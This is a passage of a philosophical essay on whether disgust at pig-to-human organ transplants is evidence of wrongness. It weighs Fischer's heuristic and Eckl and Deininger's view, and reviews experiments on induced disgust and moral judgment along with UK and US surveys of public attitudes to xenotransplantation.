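The philosopher Victor Kumar defends a similar view in *Foul Behavior* (2017). He points to research in which people often feel disgust at cheating, dishonesty and exploitation, and argues that the emotion fits these wrongs because they pollute and spread. A surgeon who tells a consenting patient the truth about a pig's kidney is not cheating or deceiving anybody. Someone might say the surgeon exploits the pig, but they would have to argue for this before calling the disgust fitting.

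### Fischer's rule

*You Disgust Me. Or Do You?* (Fileva, 2020) sets out an objection from the philosopher Alberto Giubilini that applies to any theory of this kind. If we conclude that something is wrong only because it disgusts us, the argument is circular. If we have some other reason, that reason supports the conclusion and the disgust is redundant.

Fileva replies that moral disgust is a distinct emotion directed at wrongness and that, like other moral emotions, it has authority unless there is a reason to discount it. She distinguishes it from physical disgust that has a moral cause. In the film *Black Book*, a Jewish woman hiding from the Nazis vomits at a party when she sees the man responsible for her parents' deaths playing the piano. Fileva counts this as physical disgust, even though his crimes caused it. By that standard, much of the disgust at pig organs would not be moral disgust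 either, because it is directed at flesh and not at wrongdoing. Her defence would cover only the disgust of people who perceive the transplant itself as wrong.

Fischer's theory suggests another way out of Giubilini's dilemma. A birdwatcher who has often identified birds by their song and then confirmed it by sight can reasonably trust her ear in the dark. Likewise, if disgust has proved reliable in cases where people can check it against other reasons, it might be useful in cases where they can't.

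Fischer thinks disgust can be useful in this way without tracking any property. He treats it as the trigger for a heuristic, or mental shortcut, which people apply without noticing: "If x is disgusting, and we wouldn't do x, then x is morally wrong." He claims that people who feel disgust at an act and believe "we wouldn't do that" will usually judge it wrong, and that they are sometimes justified in doing so.

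"We wouldn't do x" is a belief about how members of one's own community behave. If it meant "we think x is wrong," the rule would be circular. Neither half of the rule is enough on its own. There are many things a community wouldn't do that nobody condemns, and some of its members do disgusting jobs, such as cleaning toilets, every day. Fischer says that others don't condemn this work as long as they regard the cleaners as part of "us," though he adds that they don't always do so.

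Fischer explains why such a rule might work by drawing on the legal scholar William Miller, who thought that disgust helps mark the boundaries between communities. Meat may disgust vegetarians, for example, and forbidden food may disgust people who keep kosher. On this account, disgust indicates that someone has broken a norm that defines the group or matters a great deal to it. Whether breaking the norm is wrong depends on whether there are good reasons for it. A disgusted person doesn't need to know those reasons and may presume that others have thought the matter through. But Fischer argues that this presumption no longer holds if nobody ever produces the reasons, because their absence eventually becomes evidence that there are none.

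He illustrates this with an imaginary man called Steve. Gay sex disgusts Steve and he wouldn't have it, so at first the rule justifies him in thinking it wrong. Then he looks for a good argument against it and finds that neither he nor his community has one, so his disgust no longer justifies that belief. The same thing happens with open relationships, some kinds of pornography, and other sexual practices. When Steve later hears about people who have sex dressed as animals, he is disgusted, but the rule no longer justifies him in thinking it wrong, because he has too often found no good argument to support his disgust at sexual practices.

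Steve is also disgusted by dog fighting and by standard practices on factory farms, and in these cases he easily finds good reasons to object. Then he reads about slaughter on the best family farms, where animals live fairly well and suffer only briefly. This disgusts him too, but he can't say what is wrong with it, since he isn't convinced that animals have rights. Fischer thinks Steve may go on trusting his disgust for a while, because it has been reliable about the treatment of animals. So the usefulness of disgust can vary by domain, depending on its record in each.

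### A pig's kidney under the rule

Only people who are disgusted by pig organs can apply the rule to them. Many people are, but a patient like Falco isn't, and so can't use the rule to judge whether a transplant is wrong.

The second condition, "we wouldn't do it," is harder to settle. In 1980 nearly any community could have said this of pig kidney transplants. Now surgeons in Boston and New York perform them, regulators have approved trials, and patients volunteer. If those people count as "us," the condition fails, as it does for toilet cleaning. A community that rejects all use of animals could still say "we wouldn't." It is odd that a practice should stop counting as wrong under the rule merely because some members of the community have gone ahead with it, since this changes nothing about the pig or the patient.

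The same difficulty affects Fischer's strongest example. Factory farming disgusts Steve, but if he lives in an ordinary American town, his neighbours regularly buy factory-farmed food. Fischer sees a version of this problem with humane slaughter, and suggests that Steve may be discovering that he belongs to a different moral community than he thought. That may be true of Steve, but the same reasoning often lets a person satisfy the second condition by defining the community more narrowly.

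If the condition is met, the verdict depends on disgust's record in the relevant domain. Fischer says that people who reject Kass's conservative ideals will also deny that disgust has a great record on "new technology." A pig's kidney is new medical technology, so under that classification disgust at the transplant is nearly worthless as evidence. But the transplant is also a way of treating animals, a domain where Fischer thinks disgust has done well. If it is classified that way, the same rule makes the disgust a reason to presume the transplant wrong.

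### Disgust's record with new medicine and with animals

Disgust has a poor reputation in medicine because of procedures that once appalled people. A post on Econlib (2009) lists vaccination, dissection, caesarean sections and the amputation of gangrenous limbs among them.

In vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body, is the best-known recent example. Research by Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe led to the first IVF birth, of Louise Brown, in 1978. According to Reason's *From Yuck to Yippee!*, the public and policymakers first reacted with "moral horror," but quickly came to approve once the baby turned out to be healthy. Edwards was suing newspapers over their coverage in the mid-1980s. He won a Nobel Prize in 2010.

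People can grow callous, so the fading of the horror does not show that it was mistaken. Scientific American's *Making Human Hamburgers* argues that people will probably come to accept any technology with a clear and necessary medical benefit, even if it first disgusts them. If so, acceptance mostly shows that a treatment is useful. A better reason to think the early critics of IVF were wrong is that the harms they predicted did not occur. Ridley's *Remember how vilifed were the IVF pioneers* quotes the science writer Robin Marantz Henig, who wrote in *The New York Times* that the "nightmares predicted during its development almost never come true."

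Even so, the list is a biased sample, because it consists of treatments that survived. In 1946 the American neurologist Walter Freeman began performing lobotomies by driving a pick through the patient's eye socket into the brain. This horrified many other doctors, and they were right, but lobotomy rarely appears on lists of things people were wrong to find repulsive. It is also unclear how much of the early opposition to IVF was disgust, because horror can include fear for the child or a religious objection.

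Faecal transplants fit the theory better. Doctors put stool from a healthy person into the gut of a patient with *C. difficile*, a dangerous bowel infection. Most people would still find this disgusting, but they don't think it's wrong. Fischer's rule explains this because faecal transplants are now something "we" do.

Disgust is a less reliable guide to wrongs against animals than Steve's experience suggests. Fischer himself lists knowingly eating products from factory farms among the behaviours that people disapprove of but aren't disgusted by. If factory farming is wrong, disgust misses the most common way people take part in it. Disgust also leads people to condemn acts that hurt no animal. May describes interviews in which people condemned eating a dog that was already dead but couldn't name any harm in it. Many British people are revolted by horse meat but happily eat beef, although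 the cow's life and death were no better than the horse's.

Steve's method of keeping score is also flawed, because he counts how often his disgust turns out to be justified but ignores the cases where he feels none. Suppose he finds good reasons to object to nine in ten of the farming practices that disgust him. If he would also find good reasons to object to nine in ten of those that don't, his disgust is not evidence that a practice is wrong. Now suppose, again with invented figures, that 20% of the new treatments that disgust people are wrong, compared with 5% of the others. Trusting disgust would then be a mistake four times out of five, yet a treatment that disgusts people would be four times as likely to be wrong as one that doesn't. Disgust with that record would be a bad basis for banning a treatment but a good reason to examine it more closely.

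### Choosing the domain

Statisticians call this difficulty the reference class problem. An insurer estimating a 40-year-old mountaineer's chance of dying this year gets one answer from death rates for 40-year-olds and another from death rates for mountaineers. The usual advice is to use the narrowest class with enough cases, which here might be 40-year-old mountaineers.

The narrowest useful class of cases for judging disgust at pig organs is probably the medical use of animal materials inside the human body. It includes cowpox vaccine, the pig insulin that kept people with diabetes alive for decades, and heart valves made from pig tissue. Most people now think these were permissible, which counts against trusting the disgust. But someone who believes it is wrong to kill animals for human benefit will say that pig insulin and pig valves were always wrong, and that any disgust at them was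 right. Because the two sides disagree about whether disgust was right in these cases, its track record can't settle their dispute.

Classifying procedures by purpose works no better. *Scared of CRISPR*, in The Conversation, reports surveys in which most Americans accepted gene editing meant to improve a person's health or keep a child from inheriting a disease. A pig transplant has a similar purpose, but that purpose concerns only the patient, and an objector who cares about pigs will say that this classification leaves out what happens to the pig.

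Choosing the domain by what causes the disgust makes more sense. A birdwatcher's success at identifying birds by song is no reason to trust her guesses based on feathers, even when both concern the same bird. If a man recoils because foreign flesh would be inside him, his reaction belongs with earlier recoil from vaccines and insulin, whatever happened to the pig. If he recoils at the thought of an animal bred in confinement and killed for its parts, his reaction belongs with disgust at factory farms. He can find out which by imagining an identical kidney grown in a laboratory without a pig, and then a pig raised and killed in the same way for an experiment that put nothing into anybody. If only the kidney disgusts him, the good reputation of disgust at cruelty gives him no reason to trust his own disgust.

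This gives the choice of domain a principled basis, since a reaction can be trusted only about the kind of thing it responds to. Different people's disgust may therefore belong in different domains. Someone who eats bacon without qualms accepts killing pigs for food, so the killing is unlikely to be what disgusts them about a pig kidney transplant. A vegan may well be disgusted by the killing. Others may be reacting to the mixing of species as such, which belongs in neither domain. Finding out how common each reaction is would require asking people and running experiments.

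### Disgust as a reason to look

In 2024, Konstantin Eckl and Konstantin Deininger developed their "tempered" rationalism, which builds on Midgley, through the example of Belgian Blue cattle. Breeders have selected these animals for double muscling, a trait that gives them far more meat than other cattle. Their muscles bulge under tight skin and their veins stand out. Vets deliver more than 90% of the calves by caesarean section because the cows have trouble giving birth naturally. The animals move less easily than other cattle, and some calves are born with tongues so large that they struggle to suckle.

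Many people find Belgian Blue cattle revolting. Eckl and Deininger point out that this revulsion can be a response to quite different things. Visible veins are no reason to condemn a breeder, but deliberately reproducing a disability to get more beef might be. Someone looking at the animal may be revolted by both and unable to tell the two reactions apart until they stop to think.

Eckl and Deininger separate two rationalist claims. They reject the psychological claim that humans have a faculty of reason entirely separate from emotion, but keep a version of the moral claim that a justified judgment must fit facts that others can also examine. Disgust can therefore be part of good moral thinking, but it doesn't justify a verdict until someone has worked out what the objection is and whether it fits the facts. They would examine a calm judgment the same way. *Reasons reflection and repugnance*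 (2016) similarly argues that repugnance may call for caution but lacks the authority "to end the conversation."

Before the examination, disgust can draw attention to a problem that people would otherwise have missed, and even weak evidence is enough for that. Afterward, Giubilini could rightly object that disgust is redundant here as well, because the examination provides all the justification. The examination may also find nothing wrong with the practice. Eckl and Deininger extend their view to cattle engineered to have no horns, which some people find disturbing. Farmers commonly burn or cut off the horns of ordinary calves, so the engineered animals may be better off.

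A greater worry is that disgust draws attention to whatever looks or sounds revolting. Belgian Blue cattle look startling, whereas a chicken bred to grow too fast for its legs looks much like any other chicken. Similarly, a pig's kidney in a surgical tray is more vivid than the months the pig spent in a clean indoor pen, so people who examine only what disgusts them may overlook how the pig was kept.

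Eckl and Deininger's view differs most from Fischer's on disgust that remains after people have looked for reasons. Fischer would count it as evidence for a time where disgust had a good record, while Eckl and Deininger would want an objection that others could assess. The difference is now small for pig organs, because people who think disgust indicates a wrong beyond the known objections have had more than forty years to identify it. Surgeons, philosophers and animal advocates have argued about animal organs since at least Baby Fae's operation in 1984, and they have identified serious objections, including the risk of infection and the treatment of the animals.

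## Laboratory experiments on whether disgust changes moral judgment

As May noted about cloning, disgust that results from a moral belief can't also be evidence for it. Suppose a woman reads about how breeders raise source pigs, decides that the transplants are wrong, and months later finds that the thought of one makes her feel sick. If B stands for her belief, the disgust adds nothing when

P(R | W and B) = P(R | not W and B).

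In other words, once she has the belief, she is just as likely to feel disgust whether the belief is true or false.

Landy and Goodwin (2015) separate three possibilities in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* Disgust might result from condemning an act, it might make people harsher about an act they already condemn, or it might lead them to condemn an act they would otherwise think harmless. Experiments on causal order could undermine Kass's argument but not establish it, because even if disgust changes people's judgments, it might change them for the worse.

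### Moral dumbfounding

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt did the most to popularise the idea that feelings such as disgust come before moral judgment. In 1993 he, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias published interviews with 360 people in Brazil and the United States about acts that were disgusting or disrespectful but apparently harmed nobody. In one story a family eats its dog after a car has killed it, and in another a man has sex with a dead chicken before cooking and eating it. Many of those interviewed said such acts were morally wrong, not just bad manners.

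In later interviews, 30 students at the University of Virginia considered Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who sleep together once, use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it and keep it secret. Only about a fifth of the students said this was all right. The interviewer challenged the others' reasons, reminding those who mentioned birth defects about the contraception and those who mentioned emotional damage that the story ruled it out. Many students ran out of reasons but still insisted that the act was wrong. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding. He concluded that people usually reach a moral verdict through an emotional reaction and reason afterwards to defend it.

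The interviews are weaker evidence about disgust than they seem. May points out that the researchers neither induced disgust nor measured it directly. They asked how much a story "bothered" people, and a story can bother someone because they think the act is wrong. People who can't explain a moral judgment may also be following a rule they can't state, as English speakers do with grammar.

Critics have defended the students' reasons too. The philosopher Daniel Jacobson argued in 2012 that people can reasonably condemn Julie and Mark for taking a serious risk, even if the story says it turned out well. We condemn drunk drivers even when they get home safely. In 2015 Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman reported that many people didn't believe the siblings would escape harm, whatever the story said. Someone who doubts the story still has a reason to object, even if the interviewer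 refuses to accept it. If an interviewer asks a man to imagine a perfectly safe pig's kidney and he still objects, he may be dumbfounded, or he may not believe that such a kidney could exist.

### Hypnosis, smells and dirty desks

A better test changes how disgusted people feel while leaving the act the same. Wheatley and Haidt (2005), in *Hypnotic Disgust Makes Moral Judgments More Severe*, did this with people who were easy to hypnotise. They told the hypnotised participants to feel "a brief pang of disgust" whenever they read a particular word ("take" for half the groups, "often" for the rest) and to forget the instruction. The participants then read six short stories about wrongdoing and marked on a line how wrong each act was, and the researchers converted the marks to a scale from 0 to 100. Each story had two versions with the same meaning, one containing each trigger word. For example,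 a congressman either "will take bribes from" the tobacco lobby or "is often bribed by" it. Each participant read three stories with their own trigger word and three with the other word.

The suggestion was strong enough to affect appetite. When assistants asked "Would you like to take a cookie?", people whose trigger word was "take" took 0.53 cookies on average, compared with 1.16 for the others. Among the 45 people who had forgotten the instruction, wrongness ratings averaged 73.9 with the trigger word and 64.7 without it. In a second experiment with 63 such people, the gap was smaller, 73.4 against 69.6, and was statistically significant on only one of the researchers' two tests.

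The second experiment is best known for a story in which nobody does anything wrong. Dan, a student council representative, schedules discussions on topics that appeal to both professors and students. People rated the wrongness of his behaviour at 2.7 on average when the story lacked the trigger word and 14.0 when it included the word. Some participants invented grounds for suspicion, and one called Dan a "popularity-seeking snob."

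Several philosophers cited Dan's case as proof that disgust alone can make people condemn a harmless act. May (2014), in *Does Disgust Influence Moral Judgment?*, replies that a rating of 14 out of 100 is still close to "not at all morally wrong." Using more detailed results from an earlier draft of the hypnosis paper, May calculates that about a fifth of the participants rated Dan above 15. Only two rated him above 65. The trigger word made a statistically significant difference to ratings of just two of the six stories in the first experiment, and only of Dan's in the second.

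The story most like a pig organ transplant is about a man who eats his dead dog, since both involve putting an animal's flesh into a human body. Its average wrongness rating was about 65 with or without the trigger word. People already found the story so disgusting that hypnosis could add very little, so this result doesn't show that disgust was irrelevant.

In one experiment from *Disgust as embodied moral judgment* (2008), Simone Schnall, Haidt and two colleagues asked 120 people to judge four acts, including sex between first cousins, in a room with no added smell, a little "fart spray" or a lot of it. On a seven-point scale where lower numbers meant harsher condemnation, the average was 3.75 with no added smell, 3.15 with the mild smell and 3.18 with the strong one. The smell made people's judgments a little more than half a point harsher, but a stronger smell had no greater effect.

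In other experiments by the same team, people filled in questionnaires at a sticky desk with old food nearby, recalled a disgusting experience, or watched a scene from the film *Trainspotting* in which a drug addict searches a filthy toilet. These methods made moral judgments harsher only among people who pay close attention to their bodies, for example by noticing at once when their throat is dry. In a pilot study, people plunged an arm into something gooey, and their judgments didn't change. The researchers suggested that the source of the disgust was so obvious that people discounted the feeling.

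Some of these methods may have done more than cause disgust. Landy and Goodwin point out that people may be annoyed with an experimenter who seats them at a filthy desk, and that viewers may disapprove of the addict in the film. Discomfort alone may also make moral judgments harsher. Olatunji, Puncochar and Cox (2016), in *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments*, asked people to judge offences while holding one hand in imitation vomit, ice water or room-temperature water. Those with a hand in ice water judged most severely. A second experiment leaves some room for an effect specific to disgust, because the imitation vomit led people to recommend harsher punishment for violations of purity than for other offences, while ice water did the reverse.

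### Adding up the experiments

Landy and Goodwin combined 50 experiments, 31 published and 19 unpublished, with about 5,000 participants in total. They expressed each result as d, the difference between the disgusted and control groups' average ratings divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual ratings vary. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The table gives their figures for the experiments described above and for a 2011 experiment in which Kendall Eskine, Natalie Kacinik and Jesse Prinz gave people a bitter drink.

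| Source of the disgust | Participants | Effect on judgment (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Hypnosis, first experiment | 45 | 0.53 |
| Hypnosis, second experiment | 63 | 0.25 |
| Foul smell | 120 | 0.75 |
| Dirty desk | 43 | 0.13 |
| Disgusting memory | 69 | 0.04 |
| Toilet scene | 133 | 0.27 |
| Gooey substance | 43 | −0.12 |
| Bitter drink | 54 | 1.16 |

Across all 50 experiments, the average effect size was 0.11. With an effect that small, a disgusted person would judge more harshly than a control participant in about 53% of random pairings, compared with 50% by chance. An experiment would need about 2,600 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and the largest in the table had 133.

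Even 0.11 may be too high, because researchers and journals tend to publish experiments that find an effect. The published experiments averaged 0.17 and the unpublished ones 0.03. Small experiments give widely scattered results, so if all of them were published, about as many should fall below the true effect as above it. Landy and Goodwin found too many small published experiments with large effects. They corrected for this with a method called trim and fill, which estimated that ten low results were missing. Adding these lowered the average for the published work to −0.01, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.10. The missing results are only estimates, so the method can't prove that the effect is zero, but any effect is probably small.

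Disgust had a somewhat larger average effect, 0.21, on judgments of acts that are not normally considered wrong, like Dan's, but that average comes from only 13 experiments. In the seven unpublished ones, the effect was not statistically significant.

Smells and tastes looked like an exception, with an average effect of 0.37, partly because the bitter drink had a very large effect. In 2020 Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues repeated the bitter-drink experiment with 1,137 people in 11 studies across the United States and Europe (*Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*). As a cover story, the researchers told participants that they were studying how drinking movements affect judgment. Participants drank Swedish Bitters, fruit punch or water, then judged the six stories from the first hypnosis experiment.

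Participants found the bitters disgusting, rating them 5.84 out of 7, but the drink hardly affected their moral judgments. The average wrongness rating was 70.65 after bitters, 68.94 after water and 71.29 after punch. A more detailed analysis found that people who drank bitters judged about three points more harshly than those who drank water, but people who drank punch were at least as harsh, so disgust is unlikely to be the reason. The original study had suggested that bitters affect conservatives more than liberals. That did not happen here, although only 162 of the participants were conservatives.

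Other researchers tested whether disgust changes moral judgment only in people who are especially aware of their bodies. *The Effects of Disgust on Moral Judgments* (2016), which covers two samples totalling 1,412 people, found no direct effect of disgust and no sign that bodily awareness made a difference.

In *Scents of right and wrong* (2026), Li, Zhang and colleagues had 36 Chinese undergraduates judge the same six acts three times, each time with an open bottle of fishy essence, strawberry essence or water in front of them. The students judged cruelty, such as stepping on a kitten's tail, more harshly when they smelled fish than when they smelled strawberry. But their judgments did not differ significantly between fish and water, so the strawberry may have made them more lenient. The smells had no significant effect on judgments of impure acts such as drinking urine, although many theories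 would predict that disgust affects these judgments most.

Li and colleagues also tested 93 preschoolers. The 28 four-year-olds judged more harshly with the fishy smell than with water, but the younger and older children did not. With groups this small and so many comparisons, the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Disgust as a kind of fatigue

May concludes that disgust affects moral judgment much as tiredness does. He uses a distinction from linguistics between competence, which is what people understand about a subject, and performance, which is how they apply that understanding on a given occasion. When asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", most people answer "two," although they know the ark was Noah's. This is a performance error because it comes from inattention rather than ignorance of the story.

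May illustrates how small the effect of disgust is by comparing it with the effect of legible type, which nobody considers part of our understanding of right and wrong. In a 2009 experiment by Simon Laham and colleagues, people read a series of stories about wrongdoing, some in a clear typeface and some in one that was hard to read. They rated the fourth story 7.54 out of 10 for wrongness when it was easy to read and the first three had been hard, and 8.70 when it was hard to read and the first three had been easy.

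Intentions affect moral judgment much more than disgust does. In a story from Fiery Cushman's 2008 experiment, Jenny burns her partner's hand while they are welding. When Cushman varied what Jenny believed and wanted, average ratings moved from near one end of the scale to near the other. May infers that intentions are part of the normal process of moral judgment, whereas disgust interferes with it from outside. If so, Kass can't treat repugnance as an expression of deep moral wisdom, because repugnance isn't even part of people's ordinary understanding of morality.

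### Disgust at the act itself

These experiments pose a difficulty for May because they induced incidental disgust, which has nothing to do with the act people are judging, while Kass's argument is about integral disgust, which the act itself causes. Spraying a sour smell around a kitchen would be a poor test of whether people use smell to tell when milk has gone off, because sensible people would realise that the smell didn't come from the milk and ignore it. They might still rely completely on the smell of the milk itself. Similarly, people who ignored a bitter taste when judging a bribe may have been using their disgust sensibly.

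The failed replications help Kass in one respect. If a bad smell could easily turn approval into condemnation, moral disgust would be easy to corrupt. Joshua Greene and the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong used the early experiments to cast doubt on some moral intuitions, and May argues that the small effects weaken their case. Irrelevant disgust seldom misleads people, but that doesn't show that disgust at an act is evidence of whether the act is wrong.

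Integral disgust is hard to manipulate, because making an act more disgusting usually changes the act. In 2019, Jessica Tracy, Conor Steckler and Gordon Heltzel blocked the feeling instead, using ginger, which reduces nausea. In two experiments, people who had taken ginger judged moderately severe violations of purity less harshly than people who had taken a placebo. This is probably the best evidence against May's view, since the disgust came from the acts themselves. It suggests that nausea can contribute to moral judgments, at least in borderline cases, but it doesn't show that nausea improves them.

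Researchers can also measure both disgust and beliefs about harm to see which better predicts people's verdicts. Landy and Goodwin describe a 2011 study in which Royzman, Goodwin and Leeman gave people dilemmas where someone could prevent a serious harm only by committing incest. People's verdicts depended more on which choice they thought would do less harm than on whether they felt more disgust or more sympathy. In an earlier study, Royzman's group asked people about a dinner party guest who spits into a napkin. People's beliefs about whether the spitting had negatively affected someone predicted their verdicts better than how disgusting they found it.

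People also feel disgust at good acts. In *On the limits of the relation of disgust to judgments of immorality* (2015), participants associated disgust mainly with signs of germs, even when the act was a nurse changing an elderly patient's soiled sheets. Once the researchers separated immorality from exposure to germs, most of the connection between disgust and immorality disappeared.

In *The Limits of Appealing to Disgust*, May (2018) collects evidence that disgust usually follows moral judgment. Two studies from one laboratory recorded the brain's electrical activity and found signs that people process disgusting information after making the moral judgment. People who give up meat for moral reasons find it more disgusting than people who give it up for their health, and this doesn't seem to be because they were more easily disgusted to begin with. Similarly, many Americans seem to have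 become disgusted by smoking after coming to disapprove of it.

An animal advocate's disgust at a pig's kidney may have developed in the same way, in which case it adds nothing to their reasons for objecting to the use of animals. But this explanation works less well for someone who eats pork, has never thought about transplants, and recoils the first time they hear of one. They have had no time to form a moral belief that could have caused the disgust, though fear of contamination could have.

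Other researchers compare people who are easily disgusted with people who aren't. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2023), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, combined results from 72,443 people and found a correlation of 0.23 between how easily people feel disgust and how harshly they judge. Differences in disgust sensitivity therefore account for about 5% of the variation in harshness, but the correlation doesn't show which causes which. Landy and Goodwin suggest that strict people may notice more breaches of hygiene, such as dog mess on the pavement, and so feel disgust more often. The correlation may also not be specific to disgust or to morality. *Re-evaluating moral disgust* (2019) argues that people who are sensitive to many kinds of feeling tend to make more extreme judgments about many things.

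### Genetically modified food

Genetically modified food is a closer parallel to a gene-edited pig's kidney than stories about bribery or shoplifting are, because both the food and the kidney put something from an altered organism into the body. In a survey of Americans that Sydney Scott, Yoel Inbar and Paul Rozin published in 2016, 64% opposed genetically modified food. Of these opponents, 71% said it should be prohibited no matter how great the benefits or how small the risks. These "absolute opponents", as the researchers called them, were more easily disgusted in general than other people, and more disgusted by the idea of eating the food. Disgust also predicted support for legal restrictions after the researchers accounted for people's views of the risks and benefits.

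This disgust is integral, so the survey bears on Kass's argument more directly than the experiments with smells do. It suggests that many people's opposition doesn't depend on weighing risks against benefits, and that disgust often accompanies this opposition. But a survey can't show that the disgust came before the opposition. People who already think that genetic modification violates nature may find the food disgusting for that reason.

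In 2017 Royzman, Corey Cusimano and Leeman argued that fear predicts opposition to the food better than disgust does. This is plausible partly because people use the word "disgusting" loosely, and May cites evidence that they often use it to express anger. In 2020 Royzman's group argued that many opponents who seem absolute do care about consequences. As with the Julie and Mark story, people who think the food is dangerous may not accept a question's assumption that the risks are tiny.

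In 2015, Scott Clifford and Dane Wendell induced incidental disgust in people and asked them about genetically modified food, vaccination, smoking bans and other health policies. May reports that easily disgusted people differed from others in their views on most of these topics, but inducing disgust affected only views on regulating junk food, and only after the researchers adjusted for other variables. He suggests that easily disgusted people may be more likely to think that modified food harms the body, and that they may oppose it because of this belief rather than the feeling itself.

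## Surveys of how people react to animal organs

Anyone who wants to use Kass's argument against pig organs has to show that revulsion at them is widespread. Writers on the subject often assume it is. NHSEB's *Xeno(transplant)phobia*, a discussion case for an American high school ethics competition, says that many people have a "visceral or emotional aversion" to xenotransplantation and that surveys show it to be one of the most opposed forms of biotechnology.

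Until recently there was little good evidence about how people react to animal organs. *Meta-analysis of public perception toward xenotransplantation* (Mitchell, Lipps and colleagues, 2020) looked at 51 studies published between 1985 and 2019. Of these, 41 covered patients' opinions, but only three of those had enough data to analyse. Most of what researchers knew came from students, hospital staff and others with a stake in the field. Hospital staff are a poor guide to how common revulsion is, because their work gets them used to the insides of bodies.

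### The British survey

Al-Haboubi and colleagues carried out the first representative survey on the subject in the United Kingdom in August and September 2024. They invited members of a randomly recruited panel, which avoids the self-selection common in online polls. About 53% of those invited took part, or 3,193 people.

Before the researchers told them anything about the transplants, people chose one or more gut reactions. They mainly chose uncertainty, concern and nervousness. Many people would be nervous about any major operation, and uncertainty is closer to having no view than to disgust. Some may well have felt disgust too, but it was not the typical response.

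When asked whether animal-to-human transplants should be allowed, 19% of respondents said definitely, 46% probably, 24% probably not and 11% definitely not. In total, 65% were in favour, though 70% chose one of the two "probably" answers. Kass describes repugnance as an immediate sense that something is a violation. People who had that sense would presumably say "definitely not", and only 11% did.

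Slightly fewer people, 59%, would accept a pig's organ themselves. Of those who wouldn't, 28% still wanted the transplants to be available to others. This group makes up about 11% of the whole sample, or roughly one in six of the supporters. Some of them may think the transplants are wrong but believe patients should decide for themselves. It seems more likely that most see their reluctance as a personal matter, just as someone who could never eat snails might not object to restaurants serving them. Among people willing to take a pig's organ, 9% thought the practice should not be allowed.

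The opponents' reasons were mostly about animals. The most common were that people should not genetically modify animals solely to supply organs (31% of the reasons given) or keep them indoors in sterile conditions for that purpose (24%). *Why ask about public attitudes toward xenotransplantation now?* (Pacho, Cronin and colleagues, 2026), by members of the same team, adds that some respondents mentioned pigs' intelligence and capacity for suffering. Researchers had expected switching from primates to pigs to make the transplants more acceptable.

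Midgley would recognise these reasons, and others can examine them without sharing any feeling. But the questionnaire may have encouraged people to give them. Jessop, d'Ardenne and colleagues (2025) report in *What does the UK public think about animal-to-human organ transplants?* that people answered questions about their diet, genetic modification and the use of animals in healthcare before the questions on transplants, so these subjects were fresh in their minds. A person who simply felt sick at the idea might also have picked animal welfare from the list because it sounded more respectable.

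One worry in the survey, the mixing of animal and human DNA, resembles disgust. When the researchers asked what would concern people if doctors offered them a pig's organ, 32% chose this worry, 24% chose infection, and 32% had none of the listed concerns. Jessop and colleagues, whose institute did the fieldwork, report exactly half of each figure, perhaps because one team counted people and the other counted answers. A transplant doesn't change the patient's genes, since the organ's cells and the patient's cells each keep their own DNA. Some people may not know this, but others may be using "mixing DNA" as a scientific-sounding name for contamination.

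### The American survey

For *Public attitudes to xenotransplantation* (2024), Padilla, Hurst and colleagues surveyed 5,008 American adults in May and June 2023, before any living person had received a gene-edited pig kidney. Fewer than a fifth were familiar with xenotransplantation. In *Religion and Attitudes Toward Xenotransplantation*, Hurst, Padilla and colleagues give the answers by religious group, which can be added up to get totals for the whole sample.

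When asked about having a pig's organ put into their own bodies, 42% of Americans were uncomfortable, 41% were comfortable and the rest were neither. Only 31% were uncomfortable with using pigs' organs to help people who need a transplant. The 11-point difference would make sense if part of the discomfort is about the boundary of one's own body, even though a transplant is no more wrong when one is the patient.

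Discomfort also doesn't always lead to refusal. When the researchers asked people to suppose that a pig's organ worked as well as a human one and that they could get it much faster, 57% said they would be likely to take it and only 24% said they would be unlikely to. So at least 17% of the sample felt uncomfortable about having a pig's organ but did not expect to turn one down on those terms.

People also chose their biggest concern from a list. The lack of evidence that the transplants work and the risk of infection came first, with 29% each. About 13% were most worried that using pigs' organs isn't "natural", and another 13% about hurting animals. Disgust was not on the list, so anyone who felt it had to choose something else or write in an answer. Although few people chose hurting animals as their biggest concern, 41% felt more bad than good, or entirely bad, when the researchers asked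 directly about raising and killing pigs for their organs. Many people evidently dislike what happens to the pig but worry more about the risks to the patient.

About 46% of respondents would feel worse about transplanting organs from dogs than from pigs, compared with 24% for cows and 21% for monkeys. For about two-thirds, it made no difference whether the organ came from a pig, a cow or a monkey. If people recoiled from pig organs mainly because they think of pigs as dirty, organs from a well-kept dog should bother them less. But Americans love dogs, and many would object to killing them for any purpose.

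### Asking directly about nausea and impurity

Most surveys measure support, comfort or willingness, so readers have to guess how much disgust lies behind the answers. Devolder, Rottman and colleagues (2025) asked about disgust more directly in *Will Human-Animal Chimeras Cause Moral Confusion?* A chimera is an organism with cells from more than one genetic source, such as a patient with a pig's kidney. The first of their three studies surveyed 499 American adults recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

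Participants first rated the morality of putting animals' organs into people on a scale from −3 (very wrong) to 3 (very right). On average, they mildly approved (0.85), and ratings were similar for hearts (0.79) and kidneys (0.90). They then rated how far they agreed with statements about the procedure, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

| Statement about the transplant | Average rating (1–7) |
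|---|---|
| It harms animals | 4.84 |
| It is unnatural | 3.98 |
| It is unsafe | 3.37 |
| It blurs the distinction between animals and humans | 2.94 |
| It makes me feel nauseated | 2.88 |
| It is against God's will | 2.71 |
| It makes the recipient impure | 2.34 |
| It makes the recipient less human | 2.22 |
| It makes the recipient more like the animal | 2.21 |
| It changes how the recipient thinks and reasons | 2.10 |
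| It gives the recipient more animal-like sensations and emotions | 2.08 |
| It makes the recipient less morally valuable | 1.85 |
| It makes the recipient less responsible for their behaviour | 1.82 |

On average, people agreed with only one statement, that the transplants harm animals. They were neutral on whether the transplants are unnatural. They disagreed that the procedure made them feel nauseated, and disagreed more strongly that it makes the recipient impure, although disgust is supposed to be about contamination. The low ratings at the bottom of the table are reassuring for patients, because they suggest that hardly anybody in this sample thought a recipient would matter less, despite Nussbaum's worry about dehumanisation.

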